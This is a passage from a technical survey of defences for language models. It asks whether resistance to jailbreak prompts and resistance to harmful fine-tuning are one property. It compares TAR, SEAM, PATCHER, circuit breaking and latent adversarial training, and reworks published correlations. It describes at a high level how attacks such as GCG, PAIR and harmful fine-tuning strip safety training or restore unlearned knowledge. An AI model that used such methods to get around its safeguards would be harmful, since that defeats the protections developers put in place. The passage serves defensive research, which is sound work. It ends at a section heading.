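2. With δ still in place, adjust the weights so that g(f(x) + δ) produces a refusal.

A prompt can affect the answer only through the activations it produces, so training against the most damaging δ within the limit may cover prompts that nobody has tried. It also takes little compute, because activations vary continuously and the simulated attacker can use gradient descent instead of trying out tokens. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the method matched or beat R2D2, which trains on searched suffixes, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers at once, each with its own limit, usually works better. They also mix in ordinary training data to keep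 the model useful.

Neither procedure simulates an attacker who trains the model further. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking against attacks that left the weights unchanged: altered text, prefilled answers, altered activations and altered embeddings (the numbers a model first converts each token into). The rerouting loss is low once harmful text produces different activations, even if a few more training steps would change them back.

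### How developers defend against retraining

TAR puts the attacker's fine-tuning inside the developer's own training loop. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeat these steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps in their experiments, which gives weights θ′.
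2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and calculate what change to θ′ would make it safer.
3. Apply that change to θ, the weights from before the attack, together with a correction that preserves ordinary abilities.

The last step is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to trace how every step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights, which may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues instead write θ′ as θ plus a displacement and treat the displacement as a constant. They average the result over several simulated attackers, so TAR minimises the expected harm after an attack rather than the maximum harm.

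The measure of safety used in step 2 mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly, so the attacker only had to continue. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, and this eventually worked for the whole length of the simulated attack. For refusals, they trained it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Their threat model explicitly includes attackers who fine-tune and excludes those who jailbreak.

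SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compare two gradients, which are the directions in which a loss rises fastest. One, g_harm, comes from harmful examples, and the other, g_good, comes from ordinary ones. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −η × g_harm, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary tasks then changes by:

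−η × (length of g_harm) × (length of g_good) × (cosine similarity of the two)

Suppose the gradients' lengths are 2 and 3 and η is 0.01. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the attacker's step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.03, so the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful. With a similarity of −0.5, the same step raises that loss by 0.03. SEAM trains the model to make the similarity negative, so an attack that runs long enough to produce harmful answers should also destroy the model's ability to write useful ones. Because the formula is symmetrical, a customer's ordinary fine-tuning of a SEAM-trained model should make harmful answers less likely.

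SEAM's full loss has two more terms. One makes harmful answers less probable at the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its general abilities stable. Minimising the cosine term exactly would require second derivatives over all the weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate the result by shifting the weights slightly and recalculating both gradients. When they removed the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning no longer damaged general ability, so this term causes the model to self-destruct.

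TAR is expensive because, in its basic form, every update needs a new simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the displacement δ, which is the attacked weights minus the original weights θ. For the next 1,000 updates, δ stays the same while the developer trains on safe answers with the loss:

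α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

When α is 0.5, safe answers from the attacked model count as much as safe answers from the released one. The developer then simulates a new attack from the updated weights, for 15 rounds in all. This takes 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with at least 64 for basic TAR.

Reusing δ makes sense as long as θ moves only a little, because an attack from slightly different weights would follow nearly the same path. The paper bounds the resulting error in the training gradient. Reusing δ for longer adds a term proportional to η², which is tiny at normal learning rates, while simulating too short an attack adds a larger term, proportional to η times the number of missing steps. The analysis therefore favours reusing long attacks over recomputing short ones each time.

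When Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning defeated TAR and the other earlier defences they tested against relearning.

The methods also overlap more than the two objectives suggest. Retraining changes a model's answers by changing its activations, so training a model to withstand altered activations may also protect it against some of the changes that retraining causes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made unlearned knowledge harder to restore, and PATCHER made models harder to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues describe latent adversarial training combined with circuit breaking as algorithmically similar to TAR, and say the main difference is how the simulated attacker is set up. That difference is still substantial, because a small change to the activations for one request is a much weaker attack than hundreds of training steps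 that affect every request. Training against the weaker attack may therefore protect a model from only the mildest fine-tuning attacks.

### Outside filters and missing knowledge

A filter can make a hosted model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it more resistant to fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of a set of jailbreaks, and the company that hosts it adds a filter that blocks 99% of harmful answers. Only 0.4% of the jailbreaks now succeed. If someone obtains the weights and runs them without the filter, the rate returns to 40%, and fine-tuning the model to be harmful takes as many training steps as it did before.

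The filter isn't part of the model, so this is weak evidence about the model itself. But the boundary between model and service isn't always clear. As an alternative to circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it writes and stops the answer if they look harmful. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier. The classifier is separate code, so someone who runs the weights without it loses the protection, even though the model's activations still contain the signal that an answer is harmful.

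The filter argument applies only when the attacker has the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can keep the same filter on each customer's modified model, and the filter may stop harmful answers from both kinds of attack.

Models that lack harmful knowledge can show the opposite mismatch, resisting fine-tuning attacks but not jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove such knowledge, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. However, a prompt that supplies the missing facts can still lead these models to produce harmful output.

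This case is less decisive than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model has to find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Their filtered models also had no refusal training, so the prompt didn't get past any safeguard, and calling it a jailbreak stretches the term. The case matters more for people who have the facts but need help understanding or combining them, since a model could provide that help without having learned the facts in training.

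### What the results should look like

If the two kinds of resistance are separate, their correlation across safety methods should be weak and should change with the choice of methods. For example, four hypothetical methods might have jailbreak and fine-tuning scores of (90, 20), (80, 30), (20, 80) and (30, 90), where higher means more resistant. The correlation is −0.97. Adding four undefended models that score 0 on both tests changes it to +0.25. Undefended models fail both tests because they answer harmful requests even without an attack, so a positive correlation that depends on them would be poor evidence for a single property.

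Many methods should also pass only one of the two tests. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training should help more against jailbreaks, while TAR and SEAM should help more against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues point out that TAR and SEAM both assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, so these two methods may also have gaps.

The two-property view would be hard to defend if methods designed against only one kind of attack regularly gave similar protection against the other. PATCHER's effect on jailbreaks is one such result. More results like it, in models that kept their general abilities, would suggest that the two objectives are much closer in practice than in theory.

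## The case that resisting fine-tuning implies resisting jailbreaks, but not the reverse

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, and several co-authors hold a position between the one-property and two-property views. They treat tampering with a model's weights as a harsher test than prompting. If a model stays safe after an attacker has changed its weights, prompts alone should have little chance of making it harmful. But a model that resists every known jailbreak prompt may still become harmful after retraining.

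### Tampering as a stress test

Che and colleagues take the idea from safety engineering. Engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load, which leaves a margin for loads they didn't foresee. Developers can't foresee every jailbreak either, so Che and colleagues propose testing models with attacks stronger than prompts, such as fine-tuning, even if the company never plans to release the weights. If fine-tuning fails to bring out a harmful capability, prompts should fail too. Prompts may also fail where fine-tuning succeeds, so the test can overestimate the risk from prompts.

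Casper (2025) went further in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, arguing that fine-tuning brings out a harmful capability at least as well as any other known method, even when the capability is a backdoor that only an unknown trigger activates. Casper concluded that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for models whose weights stay private. This was a research goal, not a claim about existing models, because the best resistance at the time lasted for only dozens of examples, according to the talk.

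The implication is trivially true in one sense. Someone who holds the weights can also write prompts, so a model that is safe from everything this person might do is safe from jailbreaks. In the notation used above for the developer's two objectives:

max over t and a of H(t(θ), a) ≥ max over a of H(θ, a)

Resisting fine-tuning implies resisting jailbreaks if the attacker can both train the model and choose the prompt, because the attacker can train for zero steps and use only a jailbreak prompt. But a typical fine-tuning test retrains the model and then gives it plain requests. It estimates the maximum of H(t(θ)), which leaves out the adversarial prompt a, so it doesn't cover jailbreak prompts that might have worked.

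The claim is that a model that resists plain requests even after fine-tuning will probably resist jailbreaks too. The main evidence is that fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested. But fine-tuning succeeded on most of those models, and the claim is about models that resist it. Of the eight unlearning methods, only TAR mostly resisted fine-tuning, and it badly damaged the model. The best tampering attack raised the TAR model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 28% to 36%, and the best prompt attack raised it to 29%. That fits the one-way view, but we still need a reason to think the claim holds for resistant models that work well.

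### Turning an input change into a weight change

Simple algebra supplies part of that reason. A linear layer, the basic component of a neural network, multiplies a list of input numbers x by a matrix of weights W. An attacker can change the input by δx or the weights by δW:

W(x + δx) = Wx + W δx

(W + δW)x = Wx + δW x

The two outputs are equal when δW x = W δx. As long as x isn't zero, this weight change always works:

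δW = (W δx) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Multiplying δW = (W δx)xᵀ/‖x‖² by x gives W δx, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖² and cancels the denominator. The size of δW, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖W δx‖ / ‖x‖. No smaller weight change has the same effect on x.

For example, let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], x = (3, 4) and δx = (0.5, 0). The original output is (6, 4), and the changed input (3.5, 4) gives (7, 4). Here W δx = (1, 0) and ‖x‖² = 25, so:

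δW = [[0.12, 0.16], [0, 0]]

The weight change has size √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2. With the new weights, the original input gives 2.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 7 for the first number and 4 for the second, the same result as changing the input.

Suppose a developer could prove that the model stays safe on x under every change to W of size 0.2 or less. The proof would also cover every input change δx for which ‖W δx‖ is at most 1, because dividing ‖W δx‖ by ‖x‖ = 5 then gives at most 0.2. A guarantee against all small weight changes therefore implies a guarantee against small input changes, which is the main formal argument for the one-way view.

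The equivalence holds for only one input at a time. For x′ = (4, −3), the same δW contributes 0.12 × 4 − 0.16 × 3 = 0, so the output stays at (8, −3). Adding δx to x′ would have changed the output to (9, −3). A weight change that reproduces a jailbreak's effect on one request may have no effect on another.

For a single layer, the argument also works in reverse if W can produce any output, because every weight change then has the same effect on x as some input change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use this to argue that a model with fragile weights must also be fragile to input changes. But the input change may not correspond to any text. Each token has a fixed embedding, so an attacker who types a prompt can only use the embeddings in the vocabulary, not the points between them. Most weight changes therefore have no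 equivalent token swap, even though every token swap has an equivalent weight change.

### A guarantee for small changes

Chen and colleagues turn the forward argument into a numerical bound. They added random noise to the weights of chat models and found that the larger models performed almost the same up to some level of noise, but quickly lost their abilities above it. They call the stable region a basin. A model has a σ-basin for safety if adding noise with standard deviation σ to every weight barely lowers its safety score. With σ = 0.003, Qwen2.5-7B kept an average score of at least 0.9 on a set of harmful requests, where 1 means every answer was safe.

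They then apply randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to certify classifiers against altered inputs. If p is the average score under noise before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the average score under noise afterwards is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A small shift of the weights only slightly changes the distribution of noisy models around them, so the average score over that distribution can't change much. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and the guaranteed score is 0.61 at d = 0.003 and 0.5 at d = 0.0038. The bound holds whichever direction the weights move and whatever data or training method the attacker uses.

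The guarantee is general, but it holds only within a tiny radius. The distance d combines the changes to about 7 billion weights. If all of them moved equally, each could move by only about 0.00000005 before the guaranteed score fell to 0.5. A training step that moved each weight by 0.00001 would cover a distance of 0.84, more than 200 times the radius.

Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and their experiments show that it offers little protection against a real attacker. Qwen2.5-7B's basin for safety was as wide as its basin for basic abilities, yet ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples made its safety collapse and left its other abilities intact. Random noise almost never moves a model's weights in the same direction as harmful training.

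To extend the bound to prompts, they use the model's first layer, a table that holds the embedding of every token. Replacing one token with another throughout a prompt has the same effect as overwriting the first token's entry in the table. In the formula for δW, x is now a list of zeros with a single 1, so ‖x‖ = 1 and the size of the weight change is the distance between the two embeddings. For several swaps:

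d = √(sum of the squared embedding distances)

Four swaps with distances of 0.001 each would give d = 0.002 and, with the same p and σ, a guaranteed score of 0.73.

Chen and colleagues describe this part as heuristic. It considers only the first layer and assumes that the attack keeps the division of text into tokens fairly stable. Few swaps have a negligible effect, and the examples they give of ones that do are punctuation marks and pairs such as "hi" with and without a leading space. The guarantee doesn't cover stories, translations or added suffixes. Even random capitalisation can fall outside it, because it changes the token boundaries. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore does imply resistance to some edits, but hardly anyone would call those edits a jailbreak.

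Experiments on image classifiers suggest that resistance to weight changes brings some resistance to altered inputs. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), Zhang, He and colleagues trained classifiers to withstand small weight changes and then attacked them with slightly altered images. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Two versions of training directly on altered images gave more protection, with 52.4% and 57.5% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 58.3% and 64.2%. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also supports the connection. It reports a correlation of 0.85 between resistance to altered images and flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the weights change.

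These attacks make only small changes to each image, so they stay within the range where the algebra applies. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness implies robustness near a given input but not far from it. Inputs that fool a network often lie in large, flat regions where the model is, in the paper's words, "confidently wrong". Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but reply that fine-tuning moves a large model's weights only a short way, whereas an attacker who searches over inputs can move any distance. That reply supports their guarantee against fine-tuning but weakens the case for extending it to jailbreaks.

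### Whole prompts as weight updates

The equivalence itself doesn't require small changes. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare the attention layer's output for the current token x when it has a context C, written A(C, x), with its output when it has none, A(x). In the simplest case, the context has exactly the same effect as changing the small network's first weight matrix by:

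ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This is the earlier formula with A(x) in place of x and the context's effect on attention in place of δx. It holds for a context of any length.

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to within about 0.000001. When they fine-tuned a model on the same examples as in the context, the errors fell in a similar way, and the weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those equivalent to the context. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to current model designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. When they removed the prompt from Gemma 3 and patched its weights instead, it generated the same tokens.

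Every jailbreak therefore has an equivalent weight change, and a model immune to all weight changes would be immune to all jailbreaks. But no model can be immune to all weight changes, because an attacker can always overwrite the weights with those of a harmful model of the same architecture. Any real claim of resistance covers only weight changes up to a certain size or made by certain methods, and the change equivalent to a long jailbreak prompt may fall outside that range.

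The patch also depends on the current token, so Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated it for every token the model wrote. A jailbroken answer of 200 tokens therefore corresponds to 200 different sets of weights, whereas a fine-tuned model has to write the whole answer with one set. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a fixed update generally can't reproduce the effect of a context exactly, though it can come close. They fitted a single update to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer transformer, and with enough queries it worked nearly as well on new ones. A fixed weight change might therefore imitate a jailbreak across many requests, but an ordinary fine-tuning attack needn't produce a similar change.

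### What fine-tuning can do that prompts cannot

The other half of the one-way view is that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't imply resistance to fine-tuning. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give a theoretical reason. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in shares that sum to 1. Text placed in front of a request takes some of the total but leaves the proportions among the request's own tokens unchanged. If three tokens had shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the added text takes 0.4, they keep 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The head's output becomes:

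new output = 0.4 × (contribution of the added text) + 0.6 × (old output)

Fine-tuning can change the matrices that set these shares, so it can make the head attend most to a token it used to ignore.

Petrov and colleagues showed this with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning, which optimises invented inputs at every layer instead of choosing words, did not, because the model still attended to the smallest numbers first. Any text prompt is a special case of such a prefix, so prompts have the same limit. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention.

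This limit hardly protects a model with ordinary refusal training, because the model still has harmful skills that a prompt can bring out. It matters more for a model whose developer has removed a capability, since no prompt can restore that capability but an attacker with the weights may be able to train it back in.

The theory is less absolute than it first looked. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and the revised one says "potentially". The same three researchers later argued in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024) that, for some transformers, a suitable prefix can approximate any function in a broad class. What a prompt can do evidently depends on the model's weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026)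 also points out that the fixed proportions hold only within one layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes what the higher layers compute and therefore what they attend to. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues use probability theory to reach a similar asymmetry in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). They treat a prompt as evidence that updates a model's expectations from its original training, and they argue that some limits of this process can be overcome only by changing the weights.

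### Why surviving a fine-tuning test is not enough

The guarantee against small weight changes covers every direction, but developers train defences against particular fine-tuning attacks, such as the runs that TAR simulates, and testers also try a limited set. The two-number example shows how much a limited set of attacks can miss. When an attacker trains the layer on an input x′, gradient descent can change W only by matrices of the form v x′ᵀ, where v is some list of numbers. This changes the output for x by v (x′ᵀx). For x′ = (4, −3) and x = (3, 4), x′ᵀx = 12 − 12 = 0, so training on x′ never changes the output for x. A developer could therefore make the layer safe against every possible training run on x′ without encountering the weight change that imitates the jailbreak of x.

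Real training sets contain many inputs, and few pairs of inputs are exactly at right angles, so a real defence will usually cover more than this, though how much more has to be measured. Even a mathematical guarantee can depend on the input. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) prove that if no weight in a classifier's last layer changes by more than ε, the gap between its scores for two classes grows by at most 2ε times the sum of the activations entering that layer. Those activations vary with the input, so a bound calculated for a plain request doesn't automatically hold for a jailbreak prompt.

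A defence can also resist fine-tuning by preventing training from reaching harmful weights, without making those weights safer. SpecDef, for example, hinders training but leaves every existing jailbreak working. A prompt has the effect of a weight change but needs no training, so the defence doesn't obstruct it. The stress-test argument is sound only if the model stays safe at the altered weights, including those equivalent to jailbreaks.

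The comparison with buildings is weakest here, because an overload test applies more of the same force that the building will meet in use, whereas fine-tuning differs from prompting in kind as well as in strength. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two may work through different mechanisms, and they tested only models derived from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their input attacks stood in for unforeseen ones because the developers hadn't trained against them. A fine-tuning test must meet the same condition, because once a developer trains a model to pass it, passing is weaker evidence about any other attack.

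## Do the two kinds of resistance rise and fall together across methods?

If resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to fine-tuning are one property, a safety method that does well against one attack should usually do well against the other. Testing this requires running both kinds of attack on a set of models protected in different ways, which few researchers have done. Che and colleagues ran the largest comparison, and whether its results favour one property or two depends on which attacks and methods the calculation includes.

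### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

The study used eight unlearning methods, including TAR and circuit breaking, to suppress Llama 3 8B Instruct's knowledge of dual-use biology. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict dangerous text badly and ordinary text well. RMU disrupts the activations that dangerous text produces, RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training, and RepNoise makes those activations resemble random noise. ELM trains the model to write as if it had never learned the subject. PB&J applies projections to the activations, chosen to hurt performance on dangerous text as much as possible and on other text as little as possible. The researchers saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added a TAR model released by the method's inventors, for a total of 65 models.

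The researchers tested each model against five input-space attacks. GCG (the suffix search by Zou, Wang and colleagues) and AutoPrompt use the model's gradients to choose tokens. BEAST searches for added text to which the model assigns high probability, and PAIR uses a second language model to repeatedly revise the added text. The fifth was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

Of the six tampering attacks, one altered the embeddings, one altered the activations at a later layer, one pruned some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. One of the fine-tuning attacks used harmless encyclopedia text. The other two used biology papers, one with LoRA and one updating all the weights. "Harmful fine-tuning" below means these two attacks, although some of their runs used only papers without hazardous content.

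An attack's success was measured by how much it raised WMDP-Bio accuracy. Each attack also had to work on all questions at once, so it couldn't succeed by steering the model to the right option on a single question.

### A few dimensions, but more than one

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis on the results of 11 attacks against 65 models. This method finds a few underlying scores per model that can roughly reproduce its results on every attack. They weighted each model by its unlearning score, so broken models and barely changed ones had little influence. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If results on the attacks had varied independently and by equal amounts, three components would have accounted for about 27%.

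This partly supports the one-property view. But the first component separates the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, whereas a single property would appear as one dominant component that affected all the attacks alike.

Correlations between pairs of attacks show a similar split. Input-space attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resists one tends to resist the others. Tampering attacks correlate more weakly, both with one another and with input-space attacks. LoRA and full fine-tuning even correlate less with each other than input-space attacks do with latent-space ones. Resistance to fine-tuning may therefore not be a single property, which complicates the question of whether it is the same property as resistance to jailbreaks.

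The researchers say in the main text that the small number of components suggests the attacks exploit related mechanisms, but in an appendix they say the weaker correlations suggest tampering works through different mechanisms from prompts. Success rates alone aren't enough to show which interpretation is right.

### Mild tampering predicts jailbreaks better

Four tampering attacks (the embedding attack, the latent-space attack, pruning and harmless fine-tuning) tended to succeed on the same models as the best prompt. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved most like the input-space attacks that don't use gradients.

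Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were also the best predictors in a stricter test, where team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a proprietary prompt attack that the rest of the team couldn't see. The correlations were generally weaker than before, but these two still predicted which models the attack would work on. When the institute's own biology evaluation replaced WMDP-Bio as the outcome, most tampering attacks correlated only weakly with it, again except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

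One plausible reason is that pruning and harmless fine-tuning disturb the model slightly, without targeting the suppressed knowledge. If that is enough to bring the knowledge back, a prompt can probably recover it too. Harmful fine-tuning restores the knowledge under nearly every suppression method, so its success rate hardly distinguishes fragile methods from sturdier ones.

Harmful fine-tuning results still help predict the success of the best prompt attack when combined with results from other attacks. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict this success from the results of a few other attacks, and checked them on methods left out of the fit. Including tampering attacks increased the explained share of variation by 0.05 to 0.1. Three of the five most accurate three-attack combinations included harmful LoRA fine-tuning. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions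 for the average prompt attack.

### How often fine-tuning beats the best prompt

The stress-test argument depends on fine-tuning attacks doing at least as well as prompt attacks on each model, not on a correlation between the two. Testers can then use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of how well prompts could do. The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's hidden attack on 60.

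Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, this time measuring compliance with harmful requests. Eight had been trained to refuse, and the ninth was an "uncensored" model trained to comply. Fine-tuning got more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one. But it didn't generally beat Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation and was the strongest prompt attack in the study. Fine-tuning therefore failed to give a cautious estimate of Cascade's success, although the comparison is uneven because the tampered models received only one request at a time.

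Across the nine models, tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of the best of the five prompt attacks, but it did correlate with Cascade's. Three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack contributed to the first component in the same direction. These results look more like a single property than the unlearning results do. However, nine models can never require more than eight components, which makes the 96% less striking. The uncensored model also complied before any attack, so no attack could raise its score much, and this alone makes the attacks' results more correlated.

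### A calculation with eight methods

The view that the two kinds of resistance are one property is a claim about methods, and the 65 models cover only eight methods. For each method, the table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score and how many percentage points its WMDP-Bio accuracy rises under the best prompt attack and under the best tampering attack.

| Method | Accuracy before attack | Rise, best prompt | Rise, best tampering | Unlearning score |
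|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 2 | 42 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 8 | 31 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 7 | 32 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 1 | 36 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 14 | 47 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 2 | 40 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 1 | 8 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 1 | 33 | 0.85 |

The paper doesn't give a correlation for these eight pairs, but anyone can calculate it from the published figures. With x for the rise under prompts and y for the rise under tampering:

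r = Σ (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √[Σ (x − mean x)² × Σ (y − mean y)²]

The means are 4.5 and 33.6, so r = 160.5 / √(158 × 961.9), or about 0.41. This moderate positive correlation comes entirely from two methods. ELM, the least resistant to both kinds of attack, contributes 127 to the numerator. TAR, the most resistant to tampering and among the most resistant to prompt attacks, contributes 90. The other six together contribute −56.

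The correlation across all eight methods is 0.41, but without ELM and TAR it is about −0.62. Dropping only TAR gives 0.33, and dropping only ELM gives 0.07. Leaving out TAR is reasonable because that model could barely write fluent text, but ELM had one of the best unlearning scores, so there is no similar reason to exclude it. The −0.62 is therefore no better an estimate than the 0.41, and the difference between them mainly shows that eight methods are too few to establish much. Even if they were a random sample of independent methods, which they aren't, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.41 would run from −0.41 to 0.87.

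### Ceilings, floors and related checkpoints

The tampering scores cluster near the top of their possible range. Llama scored 70% before unlearning, and restoring lost knowledge can't be expected to raise accuracy much above that. The best tampering attack brought six of the eight methods to between 64% and 71%. The prompt scores cluster near the bottom, because the best prompt raised accuracy by only one or two points for five of the methods. Since most methods are near the highest possible score on one test and the lowest on the other, the few exceptions determine the correlation.

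A weaker attack can reveal differences that don't show when a strong attack pushes every score near the maximum. Hossain and colleagues tested two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning. StrongREJECT scores after the attack were at least 0.82 however they tuned the defences. They then weakened the attack by limiting the amount of training and mixing harmless examples in with the harmful ones. Against this attack, tuning Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B.

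The same problem affects a result in *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which describes a removable adapter that deliberately weakens a model's safety while a customer fine-tunes it. The researchers tested the adapter on two models with extra protection against attacks on their activations, one of them trained with latent adversarial training. Neither needed more than the usual number of harmful examples to lose its safety. This suggests that hardening a model against jailbreaks doesn't make its safety harder to remove by fine-tuning, but the test could have missed a real difference between the models. The usual number was in the thousands, and ten examples had been enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

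The number 65 also exaggerates how much data Che and colleagues had. Checkpoints from one training run are close relatives, so eight of them tell us much less than eight separate methods would. A standard correction for grouped data is:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × c]

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each group, and c is how similar the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. For 64 models in groups of eight, an assumed c of 0.8 gives 64 / 6.6, or about 10. The researchers recognise the problem and don't use their p-values as formal tests.

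Including checkpoints from the same training run can also produce a correlation. Early in training, the model still has most of its biology knowledge, so neither attack has much to restore. Later, both have more to restore, so their success can rise together over the run even if the unlearning methods rank differently on the two tests. The weighting reduces this effect, because early checkpoints have low unlearning scores, but doesn't remove it.

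### A smaller study with a strong correlation

A newer paper, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), reports a much higher figure. It compares PATCHER with four other training methods, including Vaccine, which trains the model to tolerate shifts in its activations, and Booster, which simulates a one-step fine-tuning attack. The researchers started from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had taught to follow instructions but not to refuse.

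The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The fine-tuning attack trains the model on harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset mixed with ordinary maths problems. ICA, one of the prompt attacks, puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

| Method | Fine-tuning | GCG | ICA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
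| Vaccine | 72.6% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

The paper again doesn't report correlations, but they can be calculated from its results. Attack success after fine-tuning correlates with the success of GCG at 0.87, ICA at 0.80 and PAIR at 0.92. These correlations are partly due to PATCHER, which does far better than the other methods on every test. Without it, they fall to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70, based on only four methods. Even with all five, the confidence interval for the 0.87 correlation is −0.05 to 0.99.

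The correlation also depends on the fine-tuning attack. Fine-tuning on two other sets of harmful examples gives correlations with GCG of 0.87 and 0.71. When the researchers repeated the BeaverTails attack at three higher learning rates, the correlations were 0.67, −0.01 and 0.91, from the lowest rate to the highest. At the middle rate, Vaccine moves from second worst to best on AdvBench, which is enough to remove the correlation because there are only five methods. Most versions of the attack still support the one-property view.

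The choice of methods also favours a positive result. Apart from ordinary safety training, every method in the fine-tuning column was designed to resist fine-tuning. The researchers ran the three prompt attacks on a model with latent adversarial training, which developers use against jailbreaks. PATCHER did clearly better than this model on GCG (15.0% against 47.0%) and slightly better on ICA and PAIR. But the paper's main fine-tuning comparison omits the latent adversarial training model, which is the one most likely to resist jailbreaks well and fine-tuning poorly.

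TAR gives another reason for caution, because it resisted fine-tuning best in the study by Che and colleagues and worst in this one. Che and colleagues used it to suppress biology knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model, while this study used it to teach refusals to a much smaller one. When the PATCHER researchers tested a TAR version of Llama 3 8B released by TAR's inventors, it beat ordinary safety training on two of three sets of harmful requests. A method's resistance evidently depends on the model and on how carefully the method is applied, so a single score per method leaves out a lot.

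### Some models were safer from the start

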